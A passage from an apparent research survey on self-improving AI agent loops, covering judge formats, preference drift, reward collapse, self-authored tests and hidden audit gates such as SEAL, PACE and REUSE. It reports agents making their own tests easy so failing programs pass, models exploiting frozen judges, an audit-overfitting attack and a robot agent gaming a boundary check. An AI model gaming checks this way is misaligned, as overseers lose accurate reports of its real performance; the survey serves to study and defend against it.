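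A test on image generation supports this. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same image model on either scores from a reward model or win rates from a pairwise judge. Training on one reward model's scores made the pictures unnaturally dark even as the reward kept rising, and training on another's made them oversaturated. The version trained on win rates avoided both faults. It scored 69.5 on a benchmark of how well images match their descriptions, against 63.6 for the better of the two score-trained versions and 61.3 before training. It also did best on three measures of image quality not used in training.

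The researchers attribute this to similar images getting almost identical scores. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so when the spread is tiny, trivial differences become strong training signals. That can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO also divides win rates by their spread. If a comparator strictly ranks eight nearly identical images, the training signals are as strong as for eight very different ones.

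The pairwise judge was also a different model from the scoring model, so the format may not explain all of the reduction in drift. But converting the scoring model's own scores into win rates also reduced drift. This suggests that part of the protection comes from using ranks, which a builder could compute from separate scores without a pairwise judge.

Other evidence favours scores. When Tripathi and colleagues also added an assertive tone to the worse of two answers, comparisons became substantially less accurate, while separate scores remained stable. A loop faces this situation whenever a revision is worse than its parent but sounds more certain. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarises earlier studies as finding that comparisons are more easily swayed by length and tone, while scores are more easily fooled by adversarial text. If so, the safer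 format depends on which kind of error the search is likely to trigger.

Comparison-based rewards have failed under training. SERL's summaries grew much longer until its developers restricted wins by length, and DPO follows the overoptimisation curve even though it learns from pairs. Landesberg found an advantage for comparisons in a single choice between two answers, but did not study repeated optimisation.

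Even without optimisation, the advantage of pairwise grading may have little to do with comparing. In a test of models that review academic papers, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) traces the advantage, which disappeared after recalibration, to where the judges placed papers on the scale, not to a better ordering. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) also describes mixed results for trained reward models. Learning from pairs improved mathematical reasoning in one study, but neither format was consistently better in Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments.

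Comparing every pair also takes a lot of compute. *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that with fewer comparisons, each candidate's reward depends on which opponents it happened to meet. The paper therefore trains the reward model on pairs, but optimises against scores that the model gives each candidate separately. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system that also trains on scores, then checks the result with both a scoring model and a pairwise one. This may catch exploits that work on only one of the two. But both models started from the same weights and learned from the same preference data, so they probably share many errors.

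Kim's table experiment tested both formats on the same candidates against a fixed measure of quality, and neither reliably beat random selection. When Kim repeated the pairwise tournament on 40 tables with four different starting draws, it picked the same winner only 20.5% of the time. For that task, changing the format could not supply information the judge didn't have.

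## How the standard shifts over many rounds

Exploitation relies on errors the comparator had from the start. The loop's standard for what counts as better can also change over many rounds, which is called preference drift. This can happen in three ways.

The comparator may change over time. Training alters its weights in the self-rewarding loops, and Adaptive Focus can switch its instructions during a run. Its context also changes if it reads its own earlier verdicts. As a result, the same pair of outputs may get opposite verdicts in rounds 1 and 50.

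A frozen comparator gives consistent verdicts on the same pair, but it may rank the agent's outputs badly as they change over later rounds. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluator drift" only for a change in the criteria and notes that a fixed but biased evaluator can also distort selection.

*When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves with a simple example that high average accuracy doesn't prevent this. In the example, the quality of 100 versions rises in equal steps from 0 to 1, and an evaluator scores them all correctly except for two neighbours, whose scores it swaps. Its average error is only about 0.0002, but if the search always proposes moving from the better neighbour to the worse one, every change the evaluator approves makes the agent worse. In 51 of 90 cases from simulated poker and other multi-agent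 games, the updates that a low-compute evaluator ranked highest included none of the truly best ones. Much of the trouble came from other players reacting to the new version, which is less of a concern for an agent that works alone.

Finally, even if the comparator applies the same standard correctly every time, each version may beat its parent while the last version loses to the first.

### Wins that lead back to the start

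Suppose a comparator checks accuracy, clarity and brevity, and picks whichever output is better on at least two of them. Three versions of an agent have these scores:

| Version | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Version B beats version A because it is clearer and shorter. C beats B because it is more accurate and clearer. But A beats C because it is more accurate and shorter. A loop that compares each child only with its parent could accept B, then C, then A again, recording three wins in a row but ending up where it started.

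The agent can even get worse. Suppose it starts with a score of 6 each for accuracy, clarity and brevity. The first change lowers accuracy by three points and raises the other two by one point each. The second change lowers clarity by three and raises the other two by one, and the third lowers brevity by three and raises the other two by one. Each child beats its parent on two of the three criteria, but the final version scores 5 on everything and would lose to the original on all three.

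The comparator counts the criteria on which an output wins and ignores how large the differences are. It would have rejected all three changes if it had added up the scores, and adding up scores with any fixed set of weights makes cycles impossible. But a language model that picks the better output "overall" may instead give the most weight to whichever difference stands out in a particular pair.

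It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Brocai and Becker's judges produced no cycles, but they ranked each collection of texts on a single scale. The harness loop that Lee and colleagues tested seems more vulnerable, because its comparator uses six criteria and compares each version only with the previous one. Loops that keep a pool of candidates have some protection, since they also compare each new candidate with older ones.

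### A rising score and a worse agent

An agent can also get steadily worse while a score rises, even without a cycle or measurement error. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a gate that runs each program on a set of tasks and counts the correct answers that arrive within a time limit. The true score also counts correct answers that arrive late.

In an example with ten tasks, the first program solves all of them but is always too slow, so the gate gives it a score of 0. Each update makes the program fast on one task but causes it to fail another.

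| Updates accepted | Solved in time (the gate's score) | Solved late | Failed | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because the gate's score rises each time, even though the true score falls by half overall. In general, with 2k tasks, the gate's score rises from 0 to k and the true score falls from 2k to k. This can happen without the programs deceiving the gate or having any information about it.

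The proof shows only that such a chain is possible, and it starts from an extreme case, a program that is always right but always late. The same problem can arise with any check that covers only part of an agent's work. For example, a comparator that reads only the agent's final report could approve a series of changes that improve the report and damage the code.

Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger budget. The builder has to include old versions in these repeats. In the example, the last program scores 5 with or without extra time, so testing it alone would show no problem. The loss becomes visible only when the original program also gets more time and scores 10.

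### Should the judge stay frozen?

Freezing the comparator prevents its standard from changing, but the agent may improve beyond what the comparator can judge. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on writing and roleplay and found that a fixed judge's scores bunched together as training went on, which made them less and less useful for telling which answers were better.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compares a frozen judge with an updated one. Its loop has three models: a Challenger that writes tasks, a Solver that answers them and a Judge that scores each answer separately. Low scores raise the Challenger's reward and high scores raise the Solver's, and the Challenger is penalized for repetitive tasks. The Solver trains on the tasks where its scores vary most, since it can sometimes do those well.

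The Judge then learns from pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Its own scores don't decide which answer in a pair counts as better. Instead, the program labels the pairs according to how the models produced the answers:

- The Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer built from solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

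These labels are often wrong. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in both orders and left out ties. It preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. It preferred the answer built from subtasks 21.1% of the time in the first iteration, less than half the time in each of the first three, and between 70% and 80% of the time later. So for the first three iterations, most of the subtask labels trained the Judge toward the wrong preference, at least by Claude's standard.

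The updated Judge still led to better results. These are average benchmark scores for a Solver with four billion parameters:

| | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Frozen Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Updated Judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The two versions did about equally well for three iterations. The one with the frozen Judge then levelled off, while the other kept improving through the tenth and final iteration. Chu and colleagues conclude that the Solver had improved to the point where the frozen Judge could no longer tell good answers from bad ones. Even so, training with the frozen Judge achieved 82% of the full gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. The results on checkable tasks are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a judge.

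The loop had more outside help than its description as "self-evolution from zero data" suggests. The Judge started as an off-the-shelf reward model, and the researchers used benchmark scores to decide when to stop training and which version to report. The Solver trained for only 150 steps over ten iterations, so the experiment doesn't rule out a later collapse.

The main argument against updating the judge is that it and the agent may settle on shared shortcuts. The agent produces outputs the judge scores highly, the judge is trained on those outputs, and its scores rise without any real improvement. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) reproduced this in a toy world with only 4,096 possible outputs, each a sequence of four symbols, which is few enough to calculate true quality exactly. When the judge was updated as often as the agent, true quality improved once and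 then stalled, while the judge's scores kept rising. By the third iteration, the agent was producing almost the same output every time.

| Judge | Final true quality | Judge's correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Updated as often as the agent | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Updated once per ten agent updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |

The frozen judge stayed more accurate, but the agent ended up hardly any better. Updating the judge slowly worked best of the three. Part of that advantage may come from avoiding bad luck, since one of the five runs with the fast-changing judge got stuck at much lower quality. Averaging several judges removed that outlier and raised the mean to 1.75, still below the result for slow updates. The models were tiny and used no language, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

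The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, a frozen judge limited progress. In *J-Zero*, the updated Judge learned from labels that did not depend on its own scores, while Sarr blames the failure on judge updates that were both fast and ungrounded. The labels a judge learns from and the speed of its updates may therefore matter more than whether it is updated.

Results for simpler rewards are also mixed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes an experiment that rewarded answers for the model's confidence in them. The model learned to exploit a frozen scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer that changed with the model held up for 150 steps. In longer runs in other experiments, training on confidence rewards still collapsed.

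### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

Some of the clearest examples of collapse come from training that uses no comparator. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems without using the solutions. The model answered each problem several times and earned a reward for every answer that matched its most common one.

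At first, training on this reward worked as well as training on the correct answers. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy on separate competition problems fell. The researchers tuned five rewards of this kind, each based on agreement or confidence, and accuracy eventually fell with nearly every setting. With the most stable settings they found, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

A test on individual problems suggests why. When He and colleagues trained the model on one problem at a time, it became more confident in its original answer in 22 of 25 cases, whether or not that answer was correct. Only three answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. The theory by Fu and colleagues predicts this pattern. The model collapsed within 600 steps when trained on 512 or more problems, but not when trained on 32 or 128. The smaller sets changed the model less, so it kept more of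 its general ability.

A model can lose almost all its accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* cites a run in which the accuracy of the model's training answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its reward rose. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports four runs with confidence rewards in which accuracy peaked at 73% to 76%. One run had fallen to 0% by step 90, and the best of the other three finished at 15%.

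In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) studied a loop in which the model also reviews its own work. They trained four code models for five rounds on programs the models had written. In different versions of the experiment, they kept every program, only those that passed a fixed check such as compiling, or only the quarter that the model rated best. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises, with the best result for each type of review.

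| Model | Before training | No review | Fixed check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model got worse under every rule. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside checks, but self-review gave the best result for three of the four models. On MBPP+, a second set of exercises, two models did better with no review than with either kind of review shown here. The fixed checks were weak, because a program can compile and still give wrong answers.

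The researchers also prove that review has no effect if the reviewer accepts everything the model writes with the same probability, because training on the accepted programs is then the same as training on all of them. There is a hint of this in the data for Qwen2.5-Coder. By the fifth round, only 32.0% of the programs that passed its own review ran successfully, compared with 33.4% when there was no review. But most of the decline came from the training itself rather than the reviewer, since SantaCoder's score fell from 17.1% to 9.2% after a single round without review.

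### What thirty rewrites kept and lost

Text can drift even when no model is being trained or acting as a judge. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) told six models to find problems in expert-written skills and improve them, 30 times in a row, without test results or other feedback. Agents built on the same models then used the rewritten skills.

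The models mostly dropped the parts of the expert skills that they would not have written themselves. The researchers had each model write ten versions of each skill from a one-sentence description of the topic, without seeing the expert's version. They then divided each expert skill into items, such as steps, rules and commands, and checked which ones the model had come up with on its own. Items that appeared in all ten of the model's versions survived the 30 rewrites 84.2% of the time, compared with 23.1% for items that appeared in none.

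The lost items mattered. The last column below shows the average pass rate after the researchers put back only the lost items that the model itself had never written.

| Benchmark | Original skill | After 30 rewrites | Expert-only items restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench (multi-step tasks) | 40.2% | 25.7% | 34.5% |
| LogicBench (logic questions) | 86.2% | 71.4% | 80.4% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | 89.7% | 78.7% | 83.1% |

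On SkillsBench, the first rewrite lowered the score by 7.1 points, about half of the total loss. On the medical calculations, using the final skills gave a lower score than using no skill (81.1%). Restoring the expert-only items recovered 8.8 points on SkillsBench, twice as much as restoring the other lost items.

The study doesn't show whether a comparator would have prevented the loss. A comparator based on the same model might not have, because it could also mistake the expert's unusual details for clutter. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested did improve without selection, perhaps because they could check their own changes.

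### Telling drift from progress

To check for drift, a builder needs to save early versions of the agent, their outputs and the comparator that judged them. Running the old and new comparators on the same saved outputs shows whether the standard has changed. Li and colleagues build a similar test into *EvoRS*. Before they change the reward system, they run the current and proposed versions on the same recent outputs, and they keep the current one if no proposal does better.

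If the judge gives scores, the builder can split the total rise into two parts:

total rise = [old(latest) − old(first)] + [new(latest) − old(latest)]

Here old(latest) is the score that the original judge gives the latest version. The first bracket measures improvement by the original standard, and the second measures the change in the standard. Suppose the original judge gives the first version 6, and the new judge gives the latest version 8. If the original judge gives the latest version 6.5, only half a point of the two-point rise is improvement by the original standard. The other 1.5 points arise because the new judge scores more leniently or by different criteria. Meta-Rewarding's judge became more lenient.

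Scores fitted to pairwise verdicts have no fixed zero point, so win rates are safer to compare across rounds. The first and latest comparators can each judge the latest version of the agent directly against the first, seeing each pair in both orders. If they disagree, the standard has changed, though the new standard may be the better one. If both prefer the first version, the agent's wins in individual rounds have not produced overall progress. If both prefer the latest, the agent may have improved, or the two comparators may share an error.

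The size of the win also matters. If each of ten successive children beats its parent 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the last child will beat the original agent 98% of the time. A result near 50% would mean that the small wins had cancelled out or formed a cycle. Twenty comparisons on different tasks are enough to tell 98% from 50%. The 60% figure should come from new comparisons, because the verdicts used to accept each child will partly reflect luck.

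Testing several saved versions can show when performance began to fall. Guo and colleagues tested the skills from rounds 1, 5, 10 and 30 on the same tasks and found that the decline started with the first rewrite. Measuring how much the text had changed would have been less useful, because the skills moved closer to the models' own writing for about five rounds and then stayed at about the same distance, while pass rates kept falling.

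A loss of variety can be another warning sign. In Sarr's toy world, the agent's outputs became nearly identical while the judge's scores were still rising. Variety also falls when an agent correctly settles on a good answer, so the loss is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove drift.

None of these tests can reveal an error that the old and new comparators share, such as a constant preference for one style of writing.

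## Hidden tests that can veto a change

Only evidence from outside the loop can reveal an error that the old and new comparators share. The simplest place to use that evidence is the gate, where a test that the agent can't see or edit can block a change that the agent's own evaluation favours. Wahi's mechanical checks have a similar veto. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared loops with and without such a test in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*.

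### Rewriting a program and its tests

In their experiment, a language model writes a program that plays an Atari video game, along with tests of how well the program plays. In each of ten rounds, the model reads the program, the tests and the latest results, then rewrites both the program and the tests. The researchers separately measure the program's true score but never feed it back into this loop. They measure it over 30 games, under conditions the model hasn't seen, such as controls that sometimes repeat the last move.

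The internal signal here is a set of self-written tests, so applying the results to pairwise comparators is an inference. An agent can make its own tests easier, but it can't edit a frozen comparator. However, tests run the program, while a comparator may only read its output. Some evidence from model judges is consistent with these results. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites a self-play study in which the share of answers that a model's own judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy on a hidden check stayed at 20%.

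Guo and colleagues tested seven models on five games. In all 35 combinations, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its own tests, yet 15 of the programs played worse than random. Six of those were Pong programs that lost every point, which is barely worse than random play (−21 against −20.7). But five of the other nine scored no points, including GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest, even though that program had a perfect score on its own tests.

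Some agents never found a working strategy, and their tests were too easy to reveal this. Others found one but lost it in later edits. In one run on Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball off a paddle, the true score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The program passed nearly all of its own tests throughout.

### A hidden audit

The researchers' remedy is SEAL, short for sealed exogenous acceptance loop. It runs the parent and the child on a small, fixed set of hidden games, separate from both the agent's tests and the final evaluation. If the parent scores b and the child scores c, SEAL accepts the child when

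c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|)

The constants δ_min and ρ set how large a drop the gate allows. After a rejection, SEAL restores the parent program and its tests, and the only feedback it gives the model is that the gate rejected the change.

A child can pass without being better than its parent, as long as it isn't clearly worse, so small losses can add up. If the gate tolerated a 10% drop and the parent scored 20, it could accept a child at 18, then a grandchild at 16.2. After ten such steps the score would be about 7, and the gate would have accepted every version. A builder could prevent this by also comparing each child with the best version accepted so far.

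The table shows the true scores on Breakout, averaged over three runs. A human reference score is 30.5.

| Model | No gate | Gate using the agent's own tests | SEAL | SEAL with audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
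| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

SEAL beat the loop with no gate for all six models. Stricter rules for the self-written tests did not help. Forbidding the agent to weaken its tests lowered the true score for four of the six models, and so did requiring each child to beat a trivial baseline. SEAL kept the agent's own tests from being the only basis for accepting a change, but it did not make those tests more reliable.

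Revealing the audit scores lowered Doubao's average from 35.1 to 12.7, but this drop could be largely luck, because its three SEAL runs were as much as 52 points apart. The average fell for five models and stayed the same for one, though three of the five drops were 3.4 points or less. These results justify keeping the scores secret as a precaution, but they don't establish how much secrecy helps.

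On three other games, SEAL did better than no gate in nine of twelve comparisons, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. DeepSeek's score on Ms. Pac-Man rose from 204 to 1,092. GPT-5.5's rose only from 779 to 801, and its runs differed by hundreds of points.

### How much the outside evidence added

Because the agents in the Breakout table did not all make the same number of proposals, Guo and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which four models made equal numbers. The average true score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 when the gate used the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. Letting the agent keep its old version based on its own tests therefore provided about 80% of SEAL's gain over no gate. Without a gate, the agents finished an average of 6.9 points below their best version, compared with about half a point with either gate.

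In the larger table, though, the five models that finished averaged 9.6 with the gate using the agent's own tests, no better than the 9.8 with no gate. The same models averaged 21.6 with SEAL. The outside evidence added from 1.5 to 12 points, depending on the comparison.

The audit can also be wrong. In a longer run with DeepSeek, SEAL replaced its best program with a child that had a higher audit score (14.2, up from 12.7) but a lower true score (13.8, down from 17.6). It then rejected all 19 later proposals, which had audit scores between 5.7 and 8.0, and never recovered the better program.

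### A limit on what any gate can do

Guo and colleagues also give a lower bound on a gate's mistakes. Let α be the chance that the gate rejects a child that is no worse than its parent, and β the chance that it accepts a child that is worse. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between good and bad children in the probability of any pattern of the gate's evidence. It ranges from 0, when the evidence looks the same for both, to 1, when the evidence is always enough to tell them apart.

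This is because a gate accepts when certain patterns of evidence occur, which happens with probability 1 − α for good children and β for bad ones, and these probabilities can't differ by more than TV.

Suppose a comparator prefers the child 60% of the time when the child is no worse, and 40% of the time when it is worse. If one verdict is the only evidence, TV is 0.2, so the two error rates must add up to at least 80%. A gate that follows the verdict rejects 40% of good children and accepts 40% of bad ones. A gate that rejected only 10% of good children would have to accept at least 70% of bad ones. To accept no bad children, a gate would have to reject at least 80% of good ones.

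Changing the acceptance rule reduces one error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires better evidence. Three independent verdicts would raise TV to about 0.3.

The bound allows for an agent's own evidence to be good. On an easy task, a comparator's verdicts may separate good children from bad ones very well. The bound also applies to gates with a hidden audit, but the audit helps only if it adds information that the agent's own evidence lacks.

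A hidden test is less useful if its grader is a language model that shares the comparator's biases. Chen and colleagues show that if the grader shares a fraction λ of the comparator's bias, the test overstates the true gain by λ times the increase in that bias. For example, if revisions inflate the comparator's scores by two points and the grader shares half of the bias, the test overstates the gain by one point.

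### How a test wears out

Every test score includes some luck, and a gate that keeps the highest score also keeps the luckiest. Chen and colleagues calculate what happens when no proposal is better or worse than the original agent and the gate accepts each new highest score. If the luck in each score is independent, the chance that the i-th score is the highest so far is 1/i. The expected number of accepted changes after N proposals is therefore

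1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

This comes to 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. The agent's score also rises each time, although the agent has not improved. In practice the rise is limited, because parent and child answer the same questions, so luck affects their scores in much the same way. Still, Chen and colleagues cite a system called Athanor in which 19 of 23 top candidates did worse on average when tested again.

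Reusing the same questions can also let the search gradually adapt to them, because later proposals depend on earlier results. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, demonstrated this with a deliberate attack that repeatedly requested exact scores from a fixed test. In all 20 runs, the test came to overstate the attacker's progress by more than the 1.64 that sampling error allowed, with an average overstatement of 3.24. The overstatement stayed below that limit when they rounded the scores, reported only new best scores, used fresh subsets of questions or released a single score at the end.

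Ordinary agents may do much less damage. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop machine-learning models for eight datasets, with up to several hundred attempts on some of them. Even though the agents saw exact scores, their results on untouched data improved along with their results on the reused test. When the agents learned only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far, the final models were as good or slightly better on all eight datasets.

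The agents overfit when they were given the test examples themselves and told to maximise the score at all costs. In that setup, 38 of 102 saved versions did more than 10% better on the reused test than on untouched data. Bertran and colleagues summarise earlier studies of the image benchmark ImageNet and of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that also found little overfitting from normal test reuse.

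Test size may partly explain why secrecy seemed to matter more in SEAL. The reused tests in Bertran and colleagues' experiments had at least 5,000 examples, which are harder to adapt to than a small set of games. Accept-or-reject feedback is still a precaution that takes little effort, and it did not slow the agents down in these experiments.

Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Only 19% accepted changes using a rule that accounts for noise, and 60% evaluated the result on tasks that had played no part in selection. The 60% figure is probably too high, since it was 45% in the part of the sample that people had classified.

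### Demanding stronger evidence

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces the rule "accept if the score went up" with a betting test. The test starts with a stake of 1 and gives the parent and child the same questions. It skips any question that both get right or both get wrong. For each remaining question, it multiplies the stake by 1.5 if only the child is right and by 0.5 if only the parent is right. It accepts the child if the stake reaches 20.

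If the child is no better than its parent, the bet is at best fair, so the stake has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds no matter when testing stops, so the gate can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Eight straight wins are enough to reach 20, but a child that loses once needs ten wins.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that were revising their prompts. When no large improvement was available, the usual rule, which reused 40 questions, accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run, and accuracy barely changed. In another test, ZayxShawn planted one large improvement among noisy proposals. PACE accepted only that improvement, while 30% to 42% of the changes the usual rule accepted brought no real gain. These results come from three to five runs per setting.

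PACE can miss small gains. With these multipliers, the stake tends to shrink unless the child wins more than 63% of the questions on which the two versions differ. A child whose true win rate on those questions is 60% will usually fail the gate, even with thousands of questions. Smaller bets would fix this, but the gate would then take longer to accept large improvements.

The 1-in-20 limit applies to each decision, not to the whole run, so 100 worthless proposals could produce five false acceptances on average. The limit also assumes that the agent did not adapt the proposal to the same questions.

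PACE can also use a comparator's preferences instead of correct answers. This would establish that the comparator really prefers the child, but the reason might be that the child's answers are longer or appear second.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method meant to give a stronger guarantee, that a whole run will probably contain no false acceptances. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes another gate with a fixed error budget, but REUSE also accounts for proposals that depend on earlier decisions.

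REUSE tells the agent only which candidate it accepted, if any. Apart from random choices made independently of the test, each possible sequence of decisions then leads to one definite set of proposals, whatever the hidden questions are. REUSE can therefore treat all the sequences that might occur as separate tests and divide its error budget among them. In round t, after p acceptances and with K candidates per round, each comparison gets an error allowance of

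δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

Here α is the allowed chance of any error in the run, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had acceptances. With α at 5%, one candidate per round and two acceptances before round ten, δ is about one in a million. REUSE uses half of δ for the acceptance test and half for estimating the agent's progress. A child would then pass if it won 21 disagreements without a loss.

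Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in a loop that improved a program for classifying types of forest. Each run had 200 rounds and reused 2,000 hidden cases. Over 30 runs, a gate that always took the best-scoring candidate accepted about 390 candidates, 75 of which brought no real improvement. REUSE accepted about 96, all of them real improvements. A rule modelled on PACE accepted four candidates that brought no real improvement.

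But the final programs were about equally accurate, with gains of 7.04 points using the simple gate and 7.02 points using REUSE, so the false acceptances did almost no lasting harm. The advantage of REUSE was a trustworthy record of which changes had helped. Dividing the error budget equally among all possible comparisons also prevented false acceptances, but accuracy then rose by only 2.35 points.

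### How many hidden cases a gate needs

PACE and REUSE accept a child only if the evidence shows that it is better, while SEAL accepts it unless the evidence shows that it is clearly worse. When there are few hidden cases, PACE and REUSE therefore miss small gains, and SEAL lets small losses through.

Sun and colleagues' formula for the smallest detectable improvement gives a rough idea of how many cases a gate needs. It works equally well for a regression, with parent and child swapped. Solved for the number of pass-or-fail cases, n, it becomes

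n ≈ 2dL / Δ²

Δ is the true difference in pass rate, d is the share of cases on which parent and child give different results, and L is ln(2/δ). The table uses d = 20%. The last column uses the one-in-a-million allowance from the example above.

| True drop in pass rate | Cases for a single comparison, δ = 5% | Cases in round ten of a REUSE run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 | 580 |
| 5 points | 590 | 2,300 |
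| 2 points | 3,700 | 14,500 |
| 1 point | 14,800 | 57,800 |

With this many cases, the test would catch roughly three in four drops of the given size. Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many cases, so detecting a one-point drop takes about 100 times as many as detecting a ten-point one.

Teams that use a comparator because labels are scarce will usually have far fewer hidden cases. Liu and colleagues' validation pools had 12 to 30 examples. With 30 hidden cases, the two versions would get different results on about six, and a single comparison at this significance level would catch the regression only if the parent won all six. A small audit can stop a collapse, such as the programs SEAL rejected that scored about half as high as the parent, but not a slow decline.

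Auditing less often can help detect slow declines. If ten accepted changes each lower the score by one point, detecting any one of them would take about 14,800 cases. Comparing the latest version with a copy saved ten rounds earlier would reveal the full ten-point loss with about 150 cases, or 300 if the two versions differed on 40% of cases. But the builder may then have to undo ten rounds of work, including any useful changes.

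More test cases don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics loop that accepted a change only after it passed replays, trials on new scenes and a held-out task. In 123 rounds, the robot never completed its target task. One check used a spherical boundary to decide whether the robot had reached its target, and the agent learned to stop exactly on that boundary.

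## Correcting the comparator against outside evidence

A hidden test can stop a bad change, but it doesn't correct the comparator, so the same error can recur in the next round. A builder can also use outside evidence to test the comparator itself and replace it if they find a better one. A hundred outputs that people have already marked can separate a good comparator from a poor one, and the better one can then judge thousands of outputs that nobody has marked. The risk is that the unmarked outputs differ from the marked ones.

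### Replacing a judge during the search

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that improves agents and their judges together. Each candidate is a folder of code that contains an agent, a judge that grades the agent's work, and a meta-agent that rewrites the folder. The search pairs a coder with a code reviewer, a paper writer with a paper reviewer, and a prover with a proof grader. The judges grade one output at a time rather than comparing two.

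The search runs in periods called epochs:

1. The program freezes one judge, which grades every agent's work until the epoch ends.
2. Meanwhile, the meta-agents write new candidates, which include new judges. The program tests these challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the frozen judge only if it scores higher on the anchor. The old judge wins ties.
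4. After a replacement, the program deletes every grade that depended on the old judge and recalculates the rankings. It keeps the results of executed tests.
5. In some runs, the outputs that the old judge had accepted become an extra test, and later judges earn credit for rejecting them.

The anchor score is deliberately cautious, so that a challenger can't take over after a short lucky streak. If a judge has been right S times and wrong F times, its score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, a value its true accuracy probably exceeds. A judge right on 8 of 9 examples scores about 0.61, while one right on 80 of 100 scores about 0.73.

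Iacob and colleagues also prove that if every judge's score is within η of its true accuracy on the anchor, the new judge can be at most 2η less accurate than the old one. With errors of up to two points, the largest possible loss is four points, which happens when the program overrates the challenger by two points and underrates the old judge by two. The proof covers only accuracy on the anchor.

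Deleting the old grades was essential. In a control run that kept them, the candidate rankings before and after the judge was replaced had a correlation of at least 0.90, so the new judge barely affected the search. A pairwise loop would face the same problem. If it stores every verdict, it can drop those of the old comparator and refit the Bradley–Terry scores to the rest, which is not possible with running Elo ratings.

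Regrading takes many model calls, so the program makes each epoch about twice as long as the one before. Total regrading then stays below twice the number of evaluations in the run.

### Better code from a poor reviewer

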